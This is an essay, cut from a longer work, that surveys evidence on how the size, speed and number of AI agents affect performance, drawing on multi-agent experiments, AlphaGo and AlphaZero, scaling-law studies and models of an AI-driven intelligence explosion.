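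A simple model explains why the middle option, ten teams of ten agents, does best. If scores follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the best of ten attempts averages m + 1.54s and the best of 100 averages m + 2.51s. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, independent agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. The teams' higher average more than makes up for their having fewer attempts. One big team gets only one attempt, so its larger size would have to raise the average from 79 to about 92 to match them.

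On the same task, Wang and colleagues compared running an agent for longer with adding a second agent. A single agent's average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours, the same total agent time as one agent working for twelve, scored 5.4 points higher than one agent. Here, adding a second agent helped more than doubling the time, contrary to Yudkowsky's ranking, although one task and one model can't establish a general rule.

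Adding a manager to assign the work made the teams worse, whereas centralised teams succeeded in finance. This suggests that a manager helps when the task has obvious parts but hurts when nobody yet knows which approach will work.

Models can also learn to work in teams. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to act as an organisation in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialist agents. All the agents shared the reward for the final result. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% as an organisation of nine. Two models without this training scored lower in the same organisation than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, so at least some losses from coordination come from a lack of training.

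The gain in quality came mostly from using more tokens. A single agent allowed to write as much as the whole organisation achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. The organisation's main advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues estimate that it reached similar results about three times as fast.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, the largest documented team of AI agents solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force.

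OpenAI began the effort on 1 September with a new internal model, which it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It assigned groups of agents to every open Millennium Prize problem and a few other problems. Agents could communicate within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it.

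The agents first succeeded on an easier problem. Nearly 100 of them worked together for about 50 hours and showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can develop a singularity with no outside force. OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler result. They also switched the agents to a newly available, better version of the model, and used the coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

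A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and verifying it. Work on Navier–Stokes produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. If the group had done all of it, each agent would have sent an average of about 270 messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens it wrote. That would mean agents mostly worked alone and occasionally shared results. A single agent writing 750 tokens a second, the top speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast service, would need about five and a half years to write 130 billion tokens.

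OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which implies about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had been working on related equations, and the announcement led to a dispute over credit. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their unpublished work.

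The run shows that a very large group can solve a deep problem within days despite coordination problems. It used nearly 80 times as many agents as the largest ScaleMAS team, and each step of the argument had to fit with the others. Mathematics suits such a group because agents can try many approaches at once, and others can check a promising argument.

But we can't tell from this run how much the number of agents contributed. The group used about 100 times as many agents as the Euler run, but it also had a harder problem, the Euler result to build on, ideas from other groups and eventually a better model. OpenAI's groups varied in size, but they worked on different versions of the problem, and OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison of their results. A hundred agents might never have found the proof, or they might have found it in a few weeks, or even in the same 88 hours if most of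 the 10,000 were following dead ends.

To measure what the extra agents added, OpenAI would have to give the same model and starting information to groups of, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, and run each group several times. Comparing the groups over the same number of hours would show how much sooner a larger group finishes. Giving them the same total number of tokens would show how much of the larger group's effort is wasted. The test would need a new problem, because a model that can read the published proof wouldn't have to discover it.

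## Whether systems that learn from scratch scale like brains

Evidence about brains helps predict how artificial networks will scale only if both gain from size for the same reasons. Evolution tuned the wiring of brains while it changed their size. A newborn animal therefore starts with a lot of useful structure, whereas an artificial network usually starts with random parameters. Researchers call a system tabula rasa, Latin for "blank slate", if it starts with little built-in knowledge of its subject and learns nearly everything from data or practice.

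No system can learn entirely from scratch. Many rules fit any set of examples, so every learner needs an inductive bias, which is an assumption that makes some solutions easier to learn than others. After 2, 4, 6 and 8, most people expect 10, but a more complicated formula could fit the same four numbers and continue with 42 (Zador, 2019, *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*). Systems differ in how much they assume and in whether the assumptions come from evolution, engineers or human data.

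### What the AlphaGo programs started with

Between 2015 and 2017, the AI laboratory DeepMind built a series of programs for Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19×19 grid to surround territory. The early versions learned to predict the moves of human experts before improving through play against themselves. They also used features of the position that people had chosen by hand. AlphaGo Zero used neither. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, compared the four versions:

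| Program | Human games and hand-made features | Best-known result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned by playing against itself, using an early version of the method that Jones later used for the board game Hex. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The version in the table had a larger network and trained for 40 days.

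To measure the value of human games, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. It started out stronger than the self-taught network, which overtook it within a day but remained worse at predicting human moves. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, because it started from human games and then used the same self-play method as AlphaGo Zero. It finished 327 points lower. This shows that a program could reach the highest level without human knowledge, but it doesn't prove that such knowledge did any harm, because the two programs may have differed in network size and length of training.

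AlphaGo Zero still had some built-in knowledge. It was given the exact rules, so it could play and score any number of practice games. Its network had the same grid layout as the board. The program also turned every position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting it, which changes nothing important in Go.

The network's design also came from people, who had developed it to recognise images. Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same games and found that replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a newer one added over 600 Elo points. Using one network both to suggest moves and to judge positions added about 600 more. Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength therefore came from human knowledge of network design rather than of Go.

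AlphaZero, its successor, started with even less knowledge of specific games. It used nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It did without the rotations and reflections, since pawns move in only one direction. It still had the rules, the grid and a description of moves by type, such as a knight's move. When that description was replaced with a plain list of moves, AlphaZero trained slightly more slowly but reached almost the same strength.

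In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, by 60 games to 40. Stockfish's developers had given it hand-made measures of pawn structure and king safety, a book of openings and a table of solved endgames, none of which AlphaZero had.

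AlphaZero passed Stockfish's level after four hours of training, but 5,000 specialised processors were generating its games. It played 44 million games in its full nine hours of chess training, while someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. AlphaZero's learning method was general, but as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, each game needed its own network, and a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

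### What a brain starts with

Many animals need far less practice. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning.

The genome is too small to list every connection in a large brain. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a full list would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome's 3 billion letters can hold about 6 billion bits, about 600,000 times too few. Zador infers that the genome holds compact rules for wiring, perhaps including a basic circuit that the cortex repeats many times.

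On this view, evolution is a slow outer loop of learning that shapes an inner loop, the learning each individual does during its life. Training a network from random parameters has to accomplish what both loops do. A fair comparison would therefore be between a network's training data and an animal's own experience plus whatever its ancestors' experience contributed through the genome.

Cannell, who argued that hardware favours many parallel minds over one fast one, drew a very different conclusion from the genome's small size. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) argues that the cortex is a general learning machine and that all significant mental algorithms are learned. Cannell accepts that the brain starts with the machinery of learning and reward, a rough layout, and a small library of simple circuits. He writes that a small learner of this kind could in principle learn anything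 a planet-sized one could, but that in practice differences in quantity can become differences in kind.

His best evidence comes from brains with unusual inputs. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region developed features typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as with normal visual cortex. Some blind people have learned to navigate by the echoes of clicks and process those echoes largely in what is usually visual cortex.

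These cases show that one piece of cortex can learn another's job, but evolution may still have contributed a lot by tuning the general learning circuit. Zador also thinks the visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring. He describes innate circuits as scaffolding for learning, so that people are born with circuitry for recognising faces but have to learn particular faces. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a middle position held by the physicist Steve Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning system that starts nearly blank and a mostly hardwired steering system that sets its goals and rewards.

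Since 2019, language models have far exceeded a young child at both language and reasoning, with designs that contain very little built-in knowledge of grammar or logic. This supports Cannell on one point over Zador, who wrote in 2019 that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning, and that merely scaling up existing approaches seemed unlikely to reach even animal intelligence. But the models learned from far more words than any child hears, so their abilities don't show that they learn as efficiently.

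Brains and networks may also scale differently because they get different amounts of experience. A person with a larger brain doesn't get more years to learn in, although species with larger brains often have longer childhoods. Developers usually give larger networks more data. According to the loss formula for language models, making a network ten times larger removes twice as much of its reducible loss if the training text also grows tenfold than if the text stays fixed. If brains behave similarly, comparing brains of different sizes understates what larger networks can gain. But evolution often improved brain design as size increased, so these comparisons may also overstate the effect of size, and nobody knows which error is larger.

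### A head start, a better coefficient or a better exponent

Built-in knowledge could help a learner by a fixed amount, a fixed multiple or a growing multiple. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues found an example of a fixed amount in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used a small network as an artificial genome, which set the starting strength of every connection in a larger network. They repeatedly trained the larger network briefly, fitted the small network to the result, and used the small network to set the larger one's starting connections again.

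For handwritten digits, about 2,000 parameters in the small network generated 600,000 in the larger one. The larger network recognised 94% of digits before any further training, compared with 98% for an ordinary network after full training. On colour photographs, a similar method gave 76% accuracy at the start, while a blank network scored 10%.

The researchers were surprised that the network with innate ability learned no faster than a blank one. On the photographs, its learning curve was the same but began further along. This head start is equivalent to a fixed amount of training, so it matters less as training grows. It can even hinder learning on a new task. A network that started with knowledge of digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a blank one.

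Larger advantages show up in the scaling law. If an error falls as a power of computation, C, then

error = F / C^γ

Here F is the coefficient and γ is the exponent. Halving F halves the error. If γ is 0.05, an unimproved design would need 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation to match that. The multiple is the same whether the developer has a small computer or a huge one.

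A better exponent gives an advantage that keeps growing. The table compares a design with a halved coefficient against two designs with the original coefficient and a better exponent. The two designs with better exponents start level with the unimproved design. Each figure is how many times as much computation the unimproved design would need to match the improved one:

| Growth in computation since the start | Coefficient halved | Exponent raised to 0.06 | Exponent raised to 0.10 |
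|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 1 million | 4 | 1,000 |
| 1-million-fold | 1 million | 16 | 1 million |
| 1-trillion-fold | 1 million | 250 | 1 trillion |

A better exponent always outweighs a better coefficient eventually, but this can take an enormous increase in computation. With an exponent of 0.06, computation would have to grow by a factor of 10^30 before the advantage reached a million. Over the range that developers can afford, a good coefficient may matter more. The value of a coefficient also depends heavily on the exponent. If γ is 1/6, halving the coefficient is equivalent to only 64 times as much computation.

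### Building in the symmetry of molecules

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) tested whether built-in knowledge can change the scaling exponent. Their networks use the types and positions of a molecule's atoms to predict its energy and the force on each atom, which are slow to calculate from quantum physics. The task has an exact symmetry, because rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it.

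The study compared four designs on up to 34 million molecules. The unconstrained network receives the relative positions of atoms and has to learn the effect of rotation from examples. EGNN, a simple symmetric network, represents directions as arrows that turn with the molecule. GemNet-OC uses distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change, and considers atoms in groups of four. eSEN represents more detailed directional patterns that also turn with the molecule.

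| Network | Exponent on computation | Fall in error from ten times the computation | Computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.142 | 28% | 132× |
| EGNN | 0.173 | 33% | 55× |
| GemNet-OC | 0.255 | 44% | 15× |
| eSEN | 0.403 | 60% | 5.6× |

The unconstrained network would need about 690 times as much computation to match the improvement eSEN gets from a tenfold increase. Symmetric networks use graphics chips less efficiently, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time in hours. The more symmetric designs still improved faster by that measure. The exponents for network size and amount of data were also higher for eSEN (about 0.8) than for the unconstrained network (about 0.3).

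Teaching the symmetry through examples did not have the same effect. Training the unconstrained network on five rotated versions of each molecule as well as the original took six times as much computation and left the exponent unchanged. In another test, the researchers used only 1% of the molecules and repeated them 100 times. Rotated copies stopped the network from memorising its examples in this test, but the exponent was still about 0.14.

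Symmetry may not explain the whole difference, because the four designs differ in other ways. GemNet-OC beats EGNN although it carries no arrows, perhaps because it processes four atoms together. Comparing versions of eSEN gives cleaner evidence, and its exponent improved when it could represent finer directional patterns. The researchers assumed that the error could fall to zero with enough computation, and each network had to fit on a single graphics chip, so the trend might not continue in much larger networks.

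However, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite a study by Brehmer and colleagues, on a different task, in which networks without built-in symmetry matched symmetric ones when given rotated examples and enough computation. Also, no theory yet explains such a large change in the exponent. A molecule with 50 atoms has 150 coordinates, and accounting for rotation removes only three of them.

### Fixed exponents in language models

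Liu and Gore attribute the exponents of language models to general features of how the networks work, and expect built-in knowledge to change only the coefficients. Besides the Chinchilla runs, they examined Pythia, a family of eight language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When they let the exponent on training time vary for four of these models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37, close to their prediction of 1/3. The evidence on width and depth was weaker because the family covers a limited range of sizes.

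They also point to Muon, a newer method of adjusting a network's parameters during training. It appears to speed up training by a constant factor while leaving the exponent about the same, as they would expect from a better coefficient. Changes to the data can have a similar effect. Han and colleagues estimate that if a transformation destroys some of the useful information in a text, the part of the loss due to limited data rises as about the 0.19 power of the factor by which the information shrinks. Halving the information raises that part by 14%, and offsetting that takes about 43% more text if the data exponent is 0.37.

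These results are consistent with the ones on molecules. Liu and Gore's explanation depends on the softmax function and on the sharply peaked probabilities that language models learn to produce with it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's networks predict energies and forces instead, so we have no reason to expect the same exponents. Liu and Gore expect other classes of networks to have different exponents, and suggest that even language models may follow different ones early in training. The exponents also aren't directly comparable, because they depend on how the error is measured. If an error falls with the 0.2 power of computation, its square falls with the 0.4 power.

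The two papers support different guesses about general AI. The results on molecules show that built-in knowledge can change the exponent when an exact rule applies to every example. Language has no known rule as strict as rotational symmetry, and the designs that Liu and Gore compared are all similar transformers. Their evidence therefore shows that ordinary changes to a transformer leave the exponent the same, but it doesn't rule out that other changes could alter it. To settle the question for language, researchers would have to train models with very different built-in assumptions on the same text, over a wide enough range of computation to tell whether an advantage grows or stays constant.

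### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument against building knowledge into AI systems in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods that use more computation, mainly search and learning, have repeatedly beaten systems built around human understanding of a subject. AlphaZero's defeat of Stockfish is a good example. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh describe the lesson as the view that large models can learn structures such as symmetry for themselves, and present their own results as evidence against it.

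A fixed coefficient can't explain the bitter lesson by itself. If built-in knowledge were always worth ten times as much computation, a system that had it would stay ahead of a similar system without it, however cheap computers became. The general system can overtake only if the built-in knowledge limits what the other system can learn or makes it harder to scale. Hand-made rules often do, as in the 2017 version of Stockfish, which judged a position by adding up weighted features and so couldn't represent a pattern that the features missed. Building in the symmetry of molecules doesn't limit learning in this way, because the symmetry is exactly true and excludes only wrong answers.

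Systems that seem to confirm the lesson also contain a lot of human design. Zador gives the example of convolutional networks, which use the same weights at every position in an image because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. AlphaGo Zero used a convolutional network. Stockfish combined the two approaches in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions but kept its specialised search, and it remained one of the strongest chess programs in the world.

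The lesson is therefore more convincing as advice about which knowledge to build in than as a reason to build in none. Assumptions that hold everywhere and let a system use more computation can remain useful as the system grows, while human opinions about good moves or useful features are more likely to limit it.

### Learning from experience instead of from people

Language models have little knowledge built into their design, but they learn from text containing facts, arguments and methods that people took centuries to work out. In this respect they are more like AlphaGo Lee than AlphaGo Zero. In 2025, Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, argued that human data would soon limit progress and that AI agents should learn mainly from their own experience.

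Some recent systems have moved in that direction. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by attempting problems and receiving rewards for right answers, without first training on worked solutions chosen for the purpose. Later that year, a system called Absolute Zero also wrote its own practice problems, which a computer checked by running code. In 2026, PaCoRe learned in a similar way to combine the conclusions of separate attempts.

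All three started from models that had already learned from large amounts of text, so they are closest to AlphaGo Master, which began with human games and then improved by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero's success suggests that starting from human data may eventually become unnecessary, but Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate unlimited practice and score it perfectly. Mathematics and programming come close, because proof checkers and tests can score many answers. In most other work, feedback is slower and less reliable, and a system that began with random actions might almost never do anything worth rewarding.

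## How size, speed and numbers enter models of AI progress

AI systems already help develop their successors. If they come to do all of the research, better AI will mean a larger and more capable research workforce, which will then build better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) presents this loop as the mechanism of a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up without more chips. Anyone who models the loop has to convert the number of copies, their clock speed and their quality into a measure of research effort, and the forecast depends heavily on how they do it.

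### The growth equation

The standard equation comes from models of human research. Let S be the level of AI software, which covers algorithms, training data and everything else that improves AI apart from more computing power. Let R be the amount of research effort. Software then improves at the proportional rate

g = a · R^λ / S^β

where a is a constant. The exponent λ is the parallelisation penalty, which economists usually set below 1 to allow for duplicated work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25, the same team makes progress 16% more slowly each time software doubles.

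A laboratory that relies on people can increase R only by hiring. Once AI does all the research, R grows with S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The pace of progress is then proportional to S^(λ − β). As software improves, progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers often write the condition λ > β as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

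Suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of software makes progress 7% faster, but if β is 0.7, r is 0.86 and each doubling makes progress 7% slower. So full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that it would, since a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that this doesn't follow if the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough.

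When growth has been steady, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates of r, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The ranges for chess and vision both include 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, which may have made new ideas easier to find than they would be with a fixed stock of chips.

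### More researchers or faster ones

The value of r determines whether progress keeps accelerating. The size of the initial jump, when AI first takes over the research, depends on λ and on what the new workforce is made of. For extra researchers working at the same speed, the equation gives:

| Exponent λ | Pace with twice as many researchers | Pace with 1,000 times as many | Researchers needed for 100 times the pace |
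|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3× | 16× | 100,000× |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 32× | 10,000× |
| 0.7 | 1.6× | 126× | 720× |

Nobody knows which row applies to AI researchers. The figures in use come from human organisations, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run didn't produce a figure for AI agents.

Researchers who think a thousand times as fast avoid this penalty. Each one can do a thousand years of thinking in a year and build on every result before choosing the next step, so the extra effort creates no new duplication. But experiments, training runs and approvals may take as long as before, and by Amdahl's law they would soon account for nearly all of the time. Using chips to run more copies is also cheaper than using them to run each copy faster, so developers can most easily add copies, which do incur the penalty.

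### Thirty copies at thirty times human speed

The most detailed forecast to treat copies and speed separately is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. It starts when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much thinking in total. It assumes that the stock of chips then stays fixed and that nobody pauses for safety checks or legal review.

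Davidson and Houlden treat research effort as a combination of thinking and computing power for experiments. In their median case, thinking has an exponent of 0.5, and the parallelisation penalty of 0.6 applies only to copies. The initial jump is therefore

30^(0.5 × 0.6) × 30^0.5 = 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

Speed contributes about twice as much as copies. With the same exponents, 900 times as much thinking would make progress about 8 times as fast if it all came from copies, and 30 times as fast if it all came from speed.

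Other methods suggested that AI of roughly this ability would make software progress 5 to 28 times faster. In one survey, five AI researchers gave answers that implied a 10-fold speed-up when asked about the total effect and a 28-fold speed-up when asked about each source separately. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements. They assume that software now doubles every three months, so with the median speed-up it would double every 11 days.

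Their estimate of r took more guesswork. They started from 1.4, a figure for computer vision, and doubled it because better training also makes AI more capable. Further adjustments for improvements after training, limited experiments, a fixed scale of hardware and the easy gains already made raised it to 4 and then lowered it to 1.2. Their range, 0.4 to 3.6, includes both strong acceleration and a rapid slowdown. Each doubling of software makes progress only about 3.5% faster at r = 1.2, compared with 13% at r = 2.5.

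They also assume that software has a ceiling and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. At the median, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the ceiling, and progress starts to slow. They put the ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting point, partly by comparison with brains. A person learns from roughly 10^9 seconds of experience with about 10^14 synapses, which is far less experience per connection than Hoffmann's rule recommends for an artificial network. If that rule held for brains, a network could match one using about 30,000 times less training computation. The rule comes from language models, so this is weak evidence of how much software can still improve.

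Davidson and Houlden then ran the model many times with parameters drawn at random from these ranges:

| Progress at recent rates | Squeezed into one year | Squeezed into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

These are years of overall AI progress, half of which they credit to software. Three years of progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software improvement. Allowing time to retrain each new model barely changed the results. A version in which AI gradually takes over the research raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%.

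Six years of progress would be equivalent to about a million times as much training computation. Davidson and Houlden quote an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a developer could use this progress to run a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. A workforce of 30,000 top experts at 30 times human speed would become 30 million researchers at 120 times human speed, each much more capable than any person. After the initial jump, Davidson and Houlden's model converts every improvement into extra copies rather than separating gains in number, speed and capability.

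### Counting cleverness as copies

The conversion expresses an improvement as the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling the efficiency of training, and using the gain to train a better model, is about as useful as quadrupling the number of copies. They base this on small machine-learning experiments and on studies of how much people's productivity increases with ability.

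One reader objected that perhaps no number of lesser minds can match a smarter one. A few months into the process, the best AI researchers might make advances in a month that no number of human-level researchers could make in that time, just as Yudkowsky argued that no number of chimpanzees could replace a person. Someone who had read and understood the whole internet would find different ideas easy than other people do. Each cleverer AI might likewise find a fresh supply of easy ideas, in which case data on human researchers running out of easy ideas would be a poor guide to AI progress.

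Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from greater ability rather than more copies, but defended converting ability into copies as a chain of small steps. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation above average is as useful as three average ones, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If every further standard deviation also multiplies the pace by 1.5, a researcher between five and six standard deviations above average makes progress ten times as fast. The model counts that person as about 500 average researchers. Davidson accepted that average researchers might be unable to do the same work, however many there were. The model wrongly assumes that copies stay useful without limit, but this doesn't matter if most of the "copies" stand for greater ability and if ability does stay useful without limit.

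The reply answers the objection that the conversion makes no sense, but it assumes that each step in ability is worth as much as the last. Nobody has measured the steps above the human range, and they could be worth more than the steps below it if every new AI finds its own supply of easy ideas. Davidson's own check suggested that the model instead overestimates the gains. The model's median settings imply that ten times as much effective training computation speeds up research fourfold, while a separate calculation, based partly on a survey of researchers at AI laboratories, gave only 2.2 times.

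Tadepalli avoids part of the problem by dividing research into tasks. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. In the alternative model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because the tasks left to humans limit progress if only efficiency improves, and a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves.

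Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for the return on efficiency and 3.45 for the return on capability. Each has to exceed 1, and both did in 49% of random draws from the plausible ranges. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws, which suggests that the supply of AI labour is a tighter limit than the range of tasks it can do. But Tadepalli treats better work on a task as equivalent to more work on it, so the objection about lesser minds still applies within each task.

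Cunningham and colleagues suggest directly measuring the effect of better AI on research. They estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that algorithms and research effort have grown at the same rate, which makes r equal to 1. The loop then sustains itself only if a 0.065-point gain raises research effort by more than 1%, which works out to about 15% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from models 16 points better than those of early 2025. Even at face value, that is only about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, though Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise.

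### How many researchers a field can absorb

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a field can use only a limited number of researchers at any moment, so a large enough workforce can't make progress arbitrarily fast, contrary to the growth equation. However many engineers join a robot factory today, its productivity won't have doubled ten minutes later, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

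For AI research, Trammell gives two reasons. First, the steps of an experiment have to happen in order, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. Second, a million researchers are useful only if they can plan work that doesn't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine what they produce. AI systems may do this much better than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. But that would raise the limit on how many researchers can usefully work together only once, while the workforce would keep growing.

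The limit itself can rise as researchers develop better ways to divide and combine work, which Trammell calls parallelization technology. An example is software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Trammell describes three cases:

- If this technology improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, the limit makes no difference and the usual forecast holds.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
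- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but doesn't keep raising it.

An estimate of r above 1 is therefore no longer enough to predict an explosion, but an estimate below 1 still rules one out on fixed hardware. The argument applies only to the number of minds. Trammell notes that AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent, and that developers may learn to build teams whose members think less alike.

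The experiments with AI teams are consistent with this, since extra agents sometimes made a team worse and a shared library let larger teams keep improving. But the experiments measured success on fixed tasks, and extra agents or a shared library might affect a field's pace of discovery differently.

Trammell proposes a closer test. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. Fixing the time separates the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of later discoveries. The researchers could see at what group size extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and then how much that size changes with better coordination tools. A result from NanoGPT might not hold for the largest models, whose experiments take much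 longer.

### Too few chips for experiments

More and faster researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments. If a workforce grows 900-fold but has the same chips, each unit of thinking has one nine-hundredth as much computing power for experiments.

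Davidson and Houlden allow for this by giving thinking an exponent of 0.5, which roughly takes the square root of any gain in speed. But their formula still lets enough thinking make up for any shortage of experiments. If instead more of either is soon useless without more of the other, progress hits a limit that no workforce can raise. Whitfill and Wu studied AI companies' spending to find out which is right, but their results were inconclusive.

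Researchers interviewed for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, thought that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them by only 40%. Davidson and Houlden's exponent would imply a slowdown of 68%, so it is cautious by this measure. However, the interviewees were guessing, and cutting computing power differs from adding many new colleagues.

Some people think AI progress is limited by how many experiments laboratories can run at close to the size of the largest models. Training runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so laboratories can't run many more full-scale tests than they could a decade ago. If small experiments are a poor guide to large models, more thinking won't help much. The ability to follow instructions or use tools, for instance, might never have shown up in experiments on models the size of GPT-2. But techniques that researchers developed on small networks,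 including the transformer, have often carried over to much larger ones.

Better judgment can reduce the number of experiments that research needs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight AI research problems. An AI model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. To reach the same score, the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much chip time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

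More thinking between experiments also seemed to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it needed about 28% less chip time for the same result, though the interval around that gain included zero. The problems were small, with quick, clear scores, and none of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a wholly new component. The results are therefore better evidence about choosing well among known methods than about finding new ones.

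### Weak links

Experiments are one example of what economists call weak links, the slowest tasks in a process, which limit the whole process when every task is essential. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a third of the US economy, output would rise by less than 20%, assuming the economy can't easily substitute one task for another. The gain would be limited because the other two-thirds of the economy would be no more productive than before.

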